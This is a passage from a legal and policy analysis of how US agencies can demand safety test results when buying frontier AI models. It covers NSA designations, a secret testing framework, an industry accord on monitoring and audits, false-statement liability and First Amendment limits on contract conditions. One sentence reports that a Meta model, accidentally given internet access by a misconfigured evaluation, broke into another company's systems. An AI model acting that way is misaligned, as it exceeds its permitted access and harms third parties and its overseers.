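The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the designation and must consult other officials first. NIST has only a consulting role in designing the process. Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its model did. Tillipman notes that the order does not require the developer's consent for a designation. The NSA could apparently designate a model whose developer never volunteered, if it could get access to the model.

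Even a buyer who learned that a model had been designated "covered" would not learn much from it. The order's benchmark measures hacking ability but not biological or chemical risks. The designation shows only that the model scored above a secret threshold, not how far above. The lack of a designation is even harder to interpret, because the model may be weak at hacking or the NSA may never have tested it. For now, the order adds little to what a purchasing official can find out, although Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form with mandatory implications.

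*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration met its August 1 deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that a meeting with industry was scheduled for August 4. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, and the administration said it did not plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10.

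Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, but that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Models with public weights appear to fall outside it. Officials want to test models that are as close to launch-ready as possible, which helps buyers because the government would be testing something close to the product on sale. A group of officials will run the review rather than a single agency.

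The review excludes open-weight models, so if agencies start to prefer reviewed models, a vendor offering an open model could lose points for missing a review it wasn't eligible for. Some smaller developers already fear that customers will drift towards "government-approved" closed models. Yet open models are in some ways the easiest for a buyer to check, because anyone can download and test them.

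Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook only the companies have seen can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith". Its point applies to purchasing too, because an agency that credits a developer for passing through a secret process is mostly trusting the officials who ran it.

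### The September accord

The White House moved towards having companies check themselves on September 29, when President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft did not sign, although it has a CAISI agreement. Two of the signatories, Meta and Nvidia, are not among CAISI's five developers. A buyer comparing vendors would therefore find that outside checks differ from one to another.

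Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to access systems they aren't authorized to use. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works. An independent external auditor assesses the same controls, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and oversees fixes.

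The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two auditors could therefore approve two companies after doing quite different work. On December 3, the companies agreed with officials to hire their external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

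I would expect nothing here to reach a purchasing official automatically, because the auditors report to the boards.

An agency that wants an audit report would have to add it to the documents it asks the vendor for under request A. The report would still deserve some caution, because independent testers make mistakes too. Nolan reports that Irregular, an outside testing company, misconfigured an evaluation and accidentally gave a Meta model internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems. New California laws begin to address the quality of auditors by creating a process for validating them.

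### From voluntary testing to a sales requirement

Tillipman explains why a developer might submit to this testing even if no law requires it. She sees three ways a voluntary process could become a mandate. Congress could write the requirement into purchasing law, as it did with Section 508. The White House could issue an order and carry it out through budget-office memos and contract clauses. Or a single agency could use its own solicitation to give vendors credit for taking part in the testing, without issuing a public rule.

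The last route is the easiest to miss. It appeals to officials because no agency wants to have picked the model that later causes a major cyber incident. If a developer has completed a government review, officials can cite it in the file to support their choice, even if the findings are secret. Agencies can give bidders credit for taking part in a review before anyone makes it a minimum requirement.

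Her two main precedents support only part of this. OMB set up FedRAMP, the security review for cloud services, in December 2011 and told agencies to use it. Eight years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed 24 agencies and found that 15 did not always use the programme. One was using 90 cloud services without a FedRAMP authorisation, and the other 14 were using 157 between them. Over the two years to July 2019, authorisations rose from 390 to 926. The programme clearly pushed vendors to get authorised, but many agencies kept buying services that weren't. Congress put the programme into statute only in December 2022.

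The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) took years to reach contracts. Tillipman traces it to a 2010 executive order on sensitive unclassified information. The Pentagon announced the certification in 2019, simplified it in 2021 after contractors complained, and began putting it into contracts in November 2025. It scheduled wider use of outside assessors for November 2026.

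OMB directed agencies to use FedRAMP from early on, and the Pentagon designed CMMC as a condition of award. Both programmes are good evidence that federal security frameworks tend to become requirements. They are weak evidence for the sequence Tillipman expects, in which a scored advantage later becomes a minimum, because neither began as a scored advantage. Both also use public standards, so a vendor can prepare and an outside assessor can check the work. A developer can't prepare for a classified threshold in the same way, and a losing bidder would find it hard to challenge one.

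Contract terms can change much faster than either precedent suggests. GSA had an AI clause in force about seven months after its first draft. The Energy Department has already told its officials to treat compliance with the "unbiased AI" principles as "material" to contract award and payment, and its clause binds subcontractors at every tier. The White House could use similar terms to make participation in frontier testing a requirement for selling to the government.

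### Accessibility reports

Vendors that sell under Section 508 usually fill in a standard form, the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template. It lists the accessibility criteria, and the vendor marks whether the product supports each one fully, partially or not at all. The vendor may hire an outside tester but doesn't have to.

Laura DeLancey, a librarian, compared library vendors' accessibility forms with her own test results in *Assessing the accuracy of vendor-supplied accessibility documentation* (2015) and found inaccurate claims. GSA's government-wide assessment for 2023 found that fewer than 30 percent of the agencies' most-viewed web pages, documents and videos fully met the accessibility standards. Agencies made much of that material themselves, so the figure is weak evidence about vendors' honesty. But it suggests that more than two decades of required documentation did not ensure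 accessible technology.

Accessibility claims are also easier to check than claims about AI safety. The criteria are public, and a buyer who doubts a claim can quickly test the product with a screen reader. Checking a claim about a model's hacking ability takes specialists, a safe test environment and perhaps a version of the model without safeguards. If buyers let errors through on accessibility forms, they will probably let more through in AI test reports.

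### Cybersecurity self-scores

Since late 2020, defence contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information have had to score themselves against 110 security requirements from NIST. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it fails to meet, down to a minimum of −203. It then enters the total in a Pentagon database, where contracting officers can see it.

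Few self-assessments are more mechanical than this one, but some scores were still badly wrong. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. Georgia Tech's research arm reported a score of 98. According to the Justice Department, that score was for a "fictitious" campus-wide system and applied to none of the systems that held defence information.

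Those two cases can't show how often contractors get their scores wrong. But in 2019, before the scoring rule, the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors it examined did not consistently use required protections such as multifactor authentication and strong passwords. The department's decision to add outside assessors suggests it did not trust self-reporting for its more sensitive work.

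The Georgia Tech allegation has a close parallel in AI. A developer might report a test of one version of a model and then sell the agency another, with different safeguards or further training. A buyer can guard against this by requiring the report to identify the exact version and settings. The parallel with MORSECORP's error is weaker, because a security control is either in place or not, whereas a model's score on a cyberattack test depends partly on how hard the testers tried. For example, a developer that allowed one attempt per network could truthfully report that the model broke into 12 of 40, even if ten attempts per network would have produced 30.

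### Secure-software attestations

After a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, OMB told federal agencies to use only software whose producer attested that it followed secure development practices. A chief executive or authorised deputy signed the standard form, which was released in March 2024, or the company could offer an outside assessment instead.

Agencies received many signed statements from vendors but very little evidence of whether they were true. In January 2025 President Biden ordered changes that would have required vendors to submit supporting material and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to validate it. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025, and in January 2026 OMB withdrew the government-wide requirement and left agencies to decide what assurance they needed.

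Of the three kinds of declaration, an attestation most resembles a developer's promise to follow its own safety framework, because both describe a process. A company can carry out every listed step and still ship a dangerous product, so an attestation is a poor substitute for a test result. But it does tell the government who signed a specific statement, which matters if the statement turns out to be false.

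### The price of a false statement

The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it uses a false statement to get paid by the government, either knowing the statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim, and a private whistleblower can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the recovery. The Justice Department has used the act against contractors it accused of misstating their cybersecurity.

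| Company | Settlement | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | $9 million (2022) | Misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity terms in federal contracts |
| Penn State | $1.25 million (2024) | Did not meet security requirements in 15 defence and NASA contracts |
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million (2025) | Lacked required controls and left a false score uncorrected |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million (2025) | Lacked required controls on a system used for 29 defence contracts |
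| Illumina | $9.8 million (2025) | Sold gene-sequencing systems with security flaws and misdescribed their security |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 (2025) | Submitted a false security score |

These are settlements, and most of the companies did not admit liability. Whistleblowers started all six cases. That is partly encouraging, because a frontier developer employs many people who know what its tests found, and one of them could sue. But it also means the government's routine checks did not uncover these cases, and an agency can't count on a whistleblower coming forward before it makes a purchase.

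The amounts are small for a frontier developer with revenue in the tens of billions of dollars. But a larger contract could lead to a larger claim, and a contractor that violates the act also risks suspension from federal business. The Illumina case is the most relevant to AI because it concerned the security of a product rather than of the contractor's own network.

A plaintiff would also have to show that the false statement was material, meaning that it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government can't settle this just by labelling a term material, although the label is relevant. The Energy Department's letter would therefore help a plaintiff but not guarantee a win. If an agency knew that a vendor's test report was wrong and kept paying anyway, the vendor would have a strong defence.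 A buyer that wants the act to deter false reports should state in the contract how it will use vendors' reports, and then use them that way.

The act works best on specific factual claims. If a developer reports 12 of 40 and its logs show 25, the government has a case similar to MORSECORP. A "moderate" risk rating is much harder to prove false because it is a judgment. Proving it false would be easier if the company's own experts had called the model "high" risk in internal messages, since that would suggest the company did not believe what it told the agency.

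The Federal Trade Commission is investigating leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices and may force them to produce documents, according to Baker Botts. The investigation also puts some pressure on vendors and, unlike the False Claims Act, doesn't depend on a government purchase.

### What developers publish without a contract

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, suggests that buyers can't rely on public reporting alone and still need to request information from vendors. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models and how people use them. The average was 40 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

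Both the indicators and the set of companies changed between editions, so the fall does not mean that every developer became more secretive. The range within one edition is more informative. Under OMB's minimum, agencies ask every vendor for a model, system or data card, and one company could respond with a detailed account while another sends a few pages of marketing.

The index also counts disclosures without verifying them. A developer earns the point for describing an evaluation even if the evaluation was poor. For the coding assistant, an agency would do better to ask each bidder for the same items: the exact model version, the tools and number of attempts it allowed the model, whether safeguards were on, and the logs behind the score. CAISI or another laboratory could then rerun part of the test to check the score.

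## The statutory power to add disclosure terms

An agency needs legal authority to demand those items from every bidder. Courts usually decide whether it has that authority before they reach a free-speech claim, so a vendor can defeat a condition without relying on the First Amendment.

An agency's authority to add a disclosure term to a single purchase is rarely in doubt. Federal competition law requires agencies to specify their needs, and allows restrictive conditions only as far as those needs or another law require. A vendor that thinks a condition goes too far can protest to the GAO before offers are due. An agency buying a coding assistant would have to explain why it needs cyberattack test results, which shouldn't be hard if the assistant will have access to the agency's networks.

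The authority is more contested when the White House wants the same term in every agency's contracts, as it did with the "unbiased AI" principles. Presidents usually base such orders on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* (Burrows and Manuel, 2012) explains that the Act lets the President prescribe policies he considers necessary to promote "economy" or "efficiency" in federal procurement.

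### The link to economy and efficiency

The leading case on that power is *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 1979. President Carter had set wage and price standards to slow inflation. The standards were generally voluntary, but he told agencies to require contractors to certify that they complied. The requirement applied to contracts above $5 million, and officials expected it to cover about $50 billion of federal purchasing. A contractor that broke the standards could lose its contract and its eligibility for future ones.

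Labour unions sued, and the court upheld the programme by six votes to three. It read "economy" and "efficiency" broadly to cover price, quality, suitability and availability. It found that the standards would hold down prices in negotiated contracts and that lower inflation would save the government money later. The court accepted that an agency might sometimes have to turn down the lowest bidder.

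The majority said that it had not written the President "a blank check". A condition must have a "sufficiently close nexus", or link, to economy and efficiency in purchasing. But the argument about inflation makes that limit hard to apply, since almost any policy that helps the whole economy could also save the government money.

The same court, the D.C. Circuit, accepted a much weaker link in *UAW-Labor Employment & Training Corp. v. Chao* (2003). President George W. Bush had ordered contractors to post notices telling employees about certain labour rights, including the right not to join a union. A trial judge ruled that federal labour law preempted the order, or left no room for it, according to KMM's *Federal Judge Invalidates Executive Order Requiring Beck Notice* (2002). The appeals court reversed by two votes to one and accepted the government's theory that workers who know their rights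 are more productive, which helps contractors finish federal work efficiently. The majority admitted that the link might look attenuated and that someone could seriously argue the opposite.

The court in *Chao* upheld an order requiring contractors to communicate specified information, so the case is useful to a government that wants disclosure. But the information concerned workers' legal rights rather than the contractor's product, and the court decided the case on statutory grounds.

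Even a broad power to set purchasing conditions cannot override other statutes. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because labour law allowed employers to hire permanent replacements. A disclosure condition would conflict with statute in the same way if Congress had given developers a right to withhold the information.

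### The disagreement over the vaccine mandate

Before the pandemic, the government could cite almost uniform support for broad presidential power. The Justice Department noted in one opinion that every court to consider the question had read the Act broadly. That changed after September 2021, when President Biden ordered contractors to follow federal workplace safety guidance, which soon required most of their employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The administration argued that vaccination would reduce absences and labour costs on federal work.

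Three federal appeals courts ruled against the mandate at the preliminary stage. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the Act lets the President make the government's own buying more efficient, but doesn't let him manage contractors' workforces to make the contractors more efficient. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress before claiming a power of vast economic and political significance.

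The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023, holding that the doctrine did not apply to the President's own actions and that the mandate had a close enough link to economy and efficiency anyway. Biden ended the mandate the following month. The Ninth Circuit then vacated its ruling because the dispute was moot, so the decision no longer binds lower courts. The Supreme Court never resolved the disagreement.

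Later cases about an order setting a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers make the law harder to predict. The Tenth Circuit upheld the order in 2024. The Ninth Circuit ruled against it later that year, although it had accepted the vaccine mandate, and the Fifth Circuit upheld it in 2025, although it had rejected the mandate. Courts in different parts of the country could therefore disagree about whether a government-wide disclosure order is lawful. The outcome would probably depend more on how closely the order relates to the purchase than on which court hears the case.

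### Test results for the purchased model and for other models

A demand for test results on the model the agency will use is closely linked to purchasing. Under *Kahn*, economy and efficiency include quality and suitability, and a coding assistant that an attacker could turn against the agency's network is poorly suited to its job. The demand should also survive the Sixth Circuit's narrower reading, because it concerns what the government is buying. The test still has to fit the use. An agency that wants a model to draft press releases would have more trouble justifying a demand for results on biological weapons.

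The agency might instead ask for results on every frontier model the vendor has trained, including unreleased ones. The government could argue that a serious accident with any of them might put the vendor out of business and interrupt the service. *Kahn* gives that argument some support, since Carter's price standard covered a company's average price increases, not only what it charged the government. The D.C. Circuit might accept the argument after *Chao*, but the Sixth Circuit probably wouldn't, because the agency would be using one purchase to supervise the vendor's whole business.

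Some information about other models is still relevant to the purchase. The assistant may be a version of a larger model with safeguards added, so tests of the larger model would help the agency judge what happens if those safeguards fail. The vendor might also plan to replace the assistant's model during the contract. An agency could limit its request to the models behind the product and any planned replacements. That would give it most of the information relevant to its use and avoid the weakest part of the legal argument.

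The major questions doctrine seems unlikely to block a request for a test report, because handing one over is a much smaller burden than vaccinating a workforce. A White House order that used contract terms to set safety rules for the whole frontier AI industry would be more vulnerable to a challenge under the doctrine.

### The preference for commercial terms

Most agencies buy frontier models as commercial products, which further limits the terms they can add. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 directed agencies to prefer commercial products where they meet the need. It also limited the clauses in contracts for those products, as far as practicable, to those that implement applicable laws or executive orders and those consistent with standard commercial practice. Under long-standing purchasing rules, a contracting officer needs a waiver to include a term that conflicts with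 customary practice. In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that reinforced the preference for commercial products.

Vendors have gone to court over this preference. Palantir, which later asked GSA to withdraw its AI clause, sued the Army in 2016 for planning to develop an intelligence system without properly considering commercial ones. It won, and the appeals court upheld the decision in 2018. The case shows that judges will enforce the preference, although the dispute was about which product to buy rather than which clauses to include.

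The preference doesn't rule out disclosure. Developers already give ordinary customers model cards and usage policies, and a request for existing test reports in confidence resembles what a careful corporate buyer might ask for. An agency would find it harder to identify a private customer that requires its supplier to publish a danger rating the customer can rewrite. An executive order can avoid this difficulty, because the statute provides separately for clauses that implement an order. But the order must then have a valid legal basis, which was the issue in *Kahn* and the vaccine cases.

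### Confidentiality of what vendors submit

A developer may worry less about giving an agency its results than about the agency sharing them with others. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information without legal authorisation. An employee who does so can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and dismissed. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies can't sue directly under the Act, but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information.

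The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court widened that exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) by ending the requirement that a company prove release would cause it substantial competitive harm. Information now qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. An unpublished cyberattack report would probably qualify if the agency promised confidentiality in the solicitation, but a score already published in the developer's system card would not.

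Another statute protects proposals in competitive purchases from public-records requests, but the protection ends for material that the agency incorporates into the contract. A developer would therefore do better to submit a sensitive report as a separate, marked document than to let the agency incorporate it. If the agency did incorporate the report, the developer would still have the exemption for commercial information.

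These rules make it easier for an agency to ask for information in confidence, but they don't guarantee secrecy. Congress or a regulation can authorise a release, and the Trade Secrets Act doesn't obviously prevent an agency from sharing a report with government testers for official purposes. The Act also doesn't bind state employees, so a developer that sells to a state has to check that state's public-records law.

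### States as buyers

The 1949 Act governs only federal purchasing. States get their authority to buy from their own laws, and the main federal limit on it is preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. When a state is buying for itself, it can often invoke the market-participant doctrine, which treats it more like a private customer. The doctrine doesn't shield every purchasing condition from preemption.

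Wisconsin barred companies from selling to the state for three years if they had broken federal labour law three times within five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted this policy because Wisconsin was punishing companies for conduct unrelated to what it was buying, and Congress had assigned enforcement of labour law to a federal agency.

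The state buyer won in the *Boston Harbor* case of 1993. A Massachusetts authority was under a court order to clean up the harbour, and it required contractors on the project, which was expected to cost billions of dollars, to accept a labour agreement that banned strikes during the work. The Court held that federal labour law did not preempt this condition, because the authority wanted to finish a particular project on time and a private owner could have demanded the same agreement.

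California would be close to *Boston Harbor* if it asked for test results on a model that its own staff will use, and closer to *Gould* if it refused to buy from any developer that had not adopted a safety policy covering its entire business. The certifications that Governor Newsom has asked state agencies to design could resemble either case, depending on whether a vendor certifies the safeguards on the product it sells or all of its conduct. Certifying all of its conduct would look more like regulation.

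Federal law can preempt a state's purchasing condition even if the condition applies only to the state's own spending. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business with Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. But preemption requires a federal law that the state's condition conflicts with, and Congress has not yet passed a general law on frontier AI.

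### The December 2025 order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the order created a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funding.

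The order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force AI developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

The order asked White House officials to draft a preemption bill but told them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on government purchasing and use of AI. This exception limits only what the officials could recommend to Congress. It would not stop the task force from suing over a purchasing condition. CBCF's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) overstates the exception by describing it as permission for states to make such rules, since states didn't need the President's permission.

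Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the President has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order cannot displace them by itself, because it is not a statute. The task force must persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. If it argued that a purchasing condition burdened interstate commerce, the state could invoke another version of the market-participant doctrine, which lets states favour their own interests when they buy.

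### Preemption bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had not generally preempted state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A June 2026 discussion draft proposed preempting state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the draft could displace duties that several states impose on developers, including their frontier safety laws.

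In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Risk transparency expressly includes the results and methods of tests for catastrophic risks. The bill's section on state laws does not have the June draft's three-year limit.

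The bill would still let states make rules "governing the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments". A state could therefore still ask for test results when it buys AI systems, even if it could no longer make every developer disclose them. The wording is less clear for cities and counties. The exception protects local governments' authority to make rules, but the rules it describes concern purchasing by "State governments". A city that requires the AI FactSheet might have to argue that this phrase includes cities, or rely on *Boston Harbor* instead.

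The bill would create new documents that federal buyers could request. Large frontier developers would have to undergo annual audits, and the largest would also need continuing assessments by licensed outside organisations. Assessment material that reaches the Commerce Department would be exempt from public-records requests. A purchasing agency could ask the vendor for a copy, but the bill doesn't require the vendor to provide one.

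The bill may change a good deal before a vote. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, an approach known as "floor preemption". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

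## Court rulings on speech conditions in contracts and grants

A vendor that can't defeat a disclosure condition on statutory grounds can still argue that the condition violates the First Amendment. It can do so even if Congress clearly authorized the condition, because the First Amendment also binds Congress. Courts have worked out the limits in disputes over family planning clinics, trash collection, workplace posters and boycotts of Israel. These cases rarely involved a seller describing its own product, so a buyer of AI has to reason from them by analogy.

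### When turning down the money is not enough

Someone who objects to a condition on government money can usually decline the money. When public libraries objected to installing filtering software in return for federal help with internet access, four Supreme Court justices answered in 2003 that the libraries could offer unfiltered access without that help.

Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not deny someone a benefit on a basis that infringes free speech, even if the person has no right to the benefit. The Supreme Court held this in *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), in which a Texas college teacher claimed that his college had declined to renew his contract because he had criticised its governing board. The doctrine displaced an older view, expressed by Oliver Wendell Holmes as a Massachusetts judge in 1892, that a policeman may have a right to talk politics but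 has no right to be a policeman.

The general rule and the exception are hard to reconcile. If a condition were constitutional whenever the recipient could decline the money, no condition could be unconstitutional. But the government must be able to attach some conditions to speech, or it couldn't hire a firm to run an anti-smoking campaign and require the advertisements to oppose smoking.

### Rust v. Sullivan: the project and the organisation

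*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) is the main precedent for a government that wants to control speech it pays for. The government gave grants to family planning clinics under the federal Title X programme. Its regulations barred staff on the funded projects from counselling patients about abortion as a method of family planning or referring them for abortions. Clinics had to keep any abortion-related work physically and financially separate from the funded project.

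The condition mainly restricted what clinics could tell patients. The challengers also argued that it compelled clinics to give patients information that promoted continuing a pregnancy. The Supreme Court upheld the regulations 5–4. The decision was final, but it rejected only a challenge to the regulations as written and did not consider how officials might apply them to a particular clinic.

The majority distinguished between the project and the organisation running it. An organisation that accepted Title X money could still perform abortions and campaign for abortion rights, as long as it did so outside the project. The Court contrasted this with a law it had struck down in 1984, which barred public broadcasters that took federal grants from airing editorials. Under that law, a station that got only 1 percent of its income from the government could not editorialise even with private money.

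*Rust* is an imperfect precedent for a contract to supply software. The clinics were talking to patients as part of a government-funded service, whereas an AI developer that hands over a test report is describing a product it wants to sell. *Rust* still helps a government buyer whose condition covers only the product, because the company can still say what it likes elsewhere. However, the Court cautioned that government funding does not always justify control over what the recipient says.

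### Umbehr and O'Hare: punishing a contractor for its speech

The Supreme Court extended the doctrine to government contractors in two cases it decided together in 1996. In both, a contractor said local officials had taken away its business because of its political speech or loyalties. Neither case involved a disclosure.

Keen Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and criticised the county's commissioners at meetings and in local newspapers, accusing them of mismanaging public money and breaking the state's open-meetings law. In 1991 the commissioners voted two to one to end his contract. He later negotiated new contracts with five of the six cities he had served.

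The county argued that contractors, unlike public employees, had no First Amendment protection against losing their government work. Umbehr argued that courts should apply strict scrutiny when the government punished a contractor for political views. By seven votes to two, the Court rejected both rules and chose the balancing test from *Pickering v. Board of Education*, which it already used for public employees.

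Under that approach, the contractor must first show that speech on a matter of public concern motivated the termination. The government can then win by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway. It can also argue that its legitimate interests as a contracting party outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. Judges must give "substantial deference" to the government's reasonable view of those interests. The opinion explains that officials need some freedom from detailed judicial supervision when they use contracting power. Courts would have applied strict scrutiny if the officials had used sovereign power against Umbehr as a citizen.

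The other case came from Northlake, Illinois, where the police called towing companies in turn from a list. O'Hare Truck Service had been on the list since 1965. When the mayor ran for re-election, his campaign asked the company's owner for a contribution. The owner refused and put up the opponent's posters at his business. The city soon dropped the company from the list. The Court held by the same seven-to-two margin that these allegations stated a First Amendment claim.

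According to the *O'Hare* opinion, also on FindLaw, some federal appeals courts had denied contractors this protection because they depend less on the government for income than employees do. The Supreme Court refused to make judges measure how much a company needs government business. That helps large AI developers, which may earn most of their revenue from private customers and could easily survive losing a federal contract. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that most contractors are corporations, which rarely lose all their business when they lose one contract, and that the rulings would invite lawsuits.

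The Court held that contractors have some protection, but it sent both cases back to lower courts without deciding whether either man should win.

*Umbehr* also left open whether the same protection covers bidders and applicants that have no existing relationship with the government, and lower courts have since disagreed. The Third Circuit refused to protect such a company in *McClintock v. Eichelberger* (1999), while the Fifth Circuit allowed a low bidder's claim in *Oscar Renda Contracting v. City of Lubbock* (2006). A developer seeking its first government contract could therefore have more trouble suing over a rejection than an established supplier would have suing over a termination.

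The gap matters most when a bidder claims officials rejected it to punish its speech. A written condition is easier to challenge because the bidder can cite the solicitation and doesn't have to prove officials' motives.

### Alliance for Open Society: adopting the government's view

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a condition that required recipients of public money to state a belief. Congress had authorised billions of dollars to fight HIV and AIDS abroad. It barred recipients from using the money to promote prostitution or sex trafficking, and nobody challenged that restriction. It also required most recipients to have a policy explicitly opposing both.

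Officials enforced the second condition by requiring each recipient to agree, in the award document, that it opposed prostitution and sex trafficking. The statement went to the funding agency, but it committed the whole organisation. Several groups worried that it would alienate some host governments, make it harder to work with prostitutes, and require them to censor their privately funded discussions of how to prevent the disease.

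The Court ruled for the groups by six votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. He admitted that the line was "hardly clear", because officials can always redefine a programme to include whatever condition they want. But he was confident that this condition was of the second kind, because an organisation that had declared its opposition to prostitution to get a grant could not claim to be neutral when it spent its own money.

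The government had tried to save the condition by letting recipients work with separate affiliates that did not take the pledge. In *Rust*, separation had helped because the organisation could say elsewhere what it could not say in the project. It did not help here because a truly separate affiliate's statements were not the recipient's own, and an affiliate that people closely identified with the recipient would make the recipient look hypocritical.

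The government also argued that federal grants would free up a recipient's private money to promote prostitution. The Court found no evidence of this. The pledge also went beyond preventing misuse of money, because it made organisations take a position.

The case reached the Court as an appeal from a preliminary injunction, a temporary block based on who is likely to win. The Court nevertheless decided the constitutional question and held that the condition violated the First Amendment. In a second ruling in 2020, it held that the organisations' foreign affiliates could not claim the same protection, because they were legally separate and had no First Amendment rights abroad.

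Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, thought the pledge was just a way to choose suitable partners. He wrote that the government may prefer people who share its aims, and that a group that disagrees loses only the grant. He considered the Court's distinction unworkable because an agency that can't demand a relevant commitment might also struggle to defend choosing applicants based on that commitment.

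Scalia's argument has some force for grants in which the recipient must promote a policy, but less for software purchases. He said that his principle would not let the government exclude companies from defence contracts for refusing to renounce prostitution, because their views on prostitution would have nothing to do with the work. An agency that wants an AI vendor to endorse its view of AI risk would need to explain why it can't buy a safe product from a company that disagrees.

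A condition that makes a vendor adopt an opinion as its own is vulnerable to challenge under *Alliance for Open Society*, even if the opinion appears in a document that only an agency reads. A request for facts about the product is less vulnerable, because a developer can report that its model broke into 12 of 40 simulated networks and still argue in public that the test is worthless.

### Labour notices on the workplace wall

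In *National Association of Manufacturers v. Perez* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld a rule that required nearly all federal contractors to post a notice in their workplaces telling employees about their right to form a union and bargain collectively. A contractor that refused could lose its contract or its eligibility for future ones.

Manufacturers complained that the notice favoured unions. It did not mention, for example, that employees can vote to remove a union, or that some can object to paying certain dues. The Labor Department had considered listing such rights but decided against it, partly for lack of space and partly because the administration had chosen a different policy.

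The court relied mainly on *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (*FAIR*, 2006). Law schools had restricted military recruiters to protest against the military's policy on gay service members, and Congress threatened to withhold some federal funding from their universities. The Supreme Court upheld the funding condition, reasoning that the schools could still criticise the policy and that students would understand that a school forced to admit recruiters did not necessarily agree with them.

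The court in *Perez* treated the labour notice similarly. The notice carried the Labor Department's name and seal, so employees were unlikely to mistake it for their employer's opinion. A contractor could post its own reply beside the notice, add the rights the department had omitted, or decline federal contracts. The court didn't think it mattered that the notice was one-sided, because the government can choose its own message.

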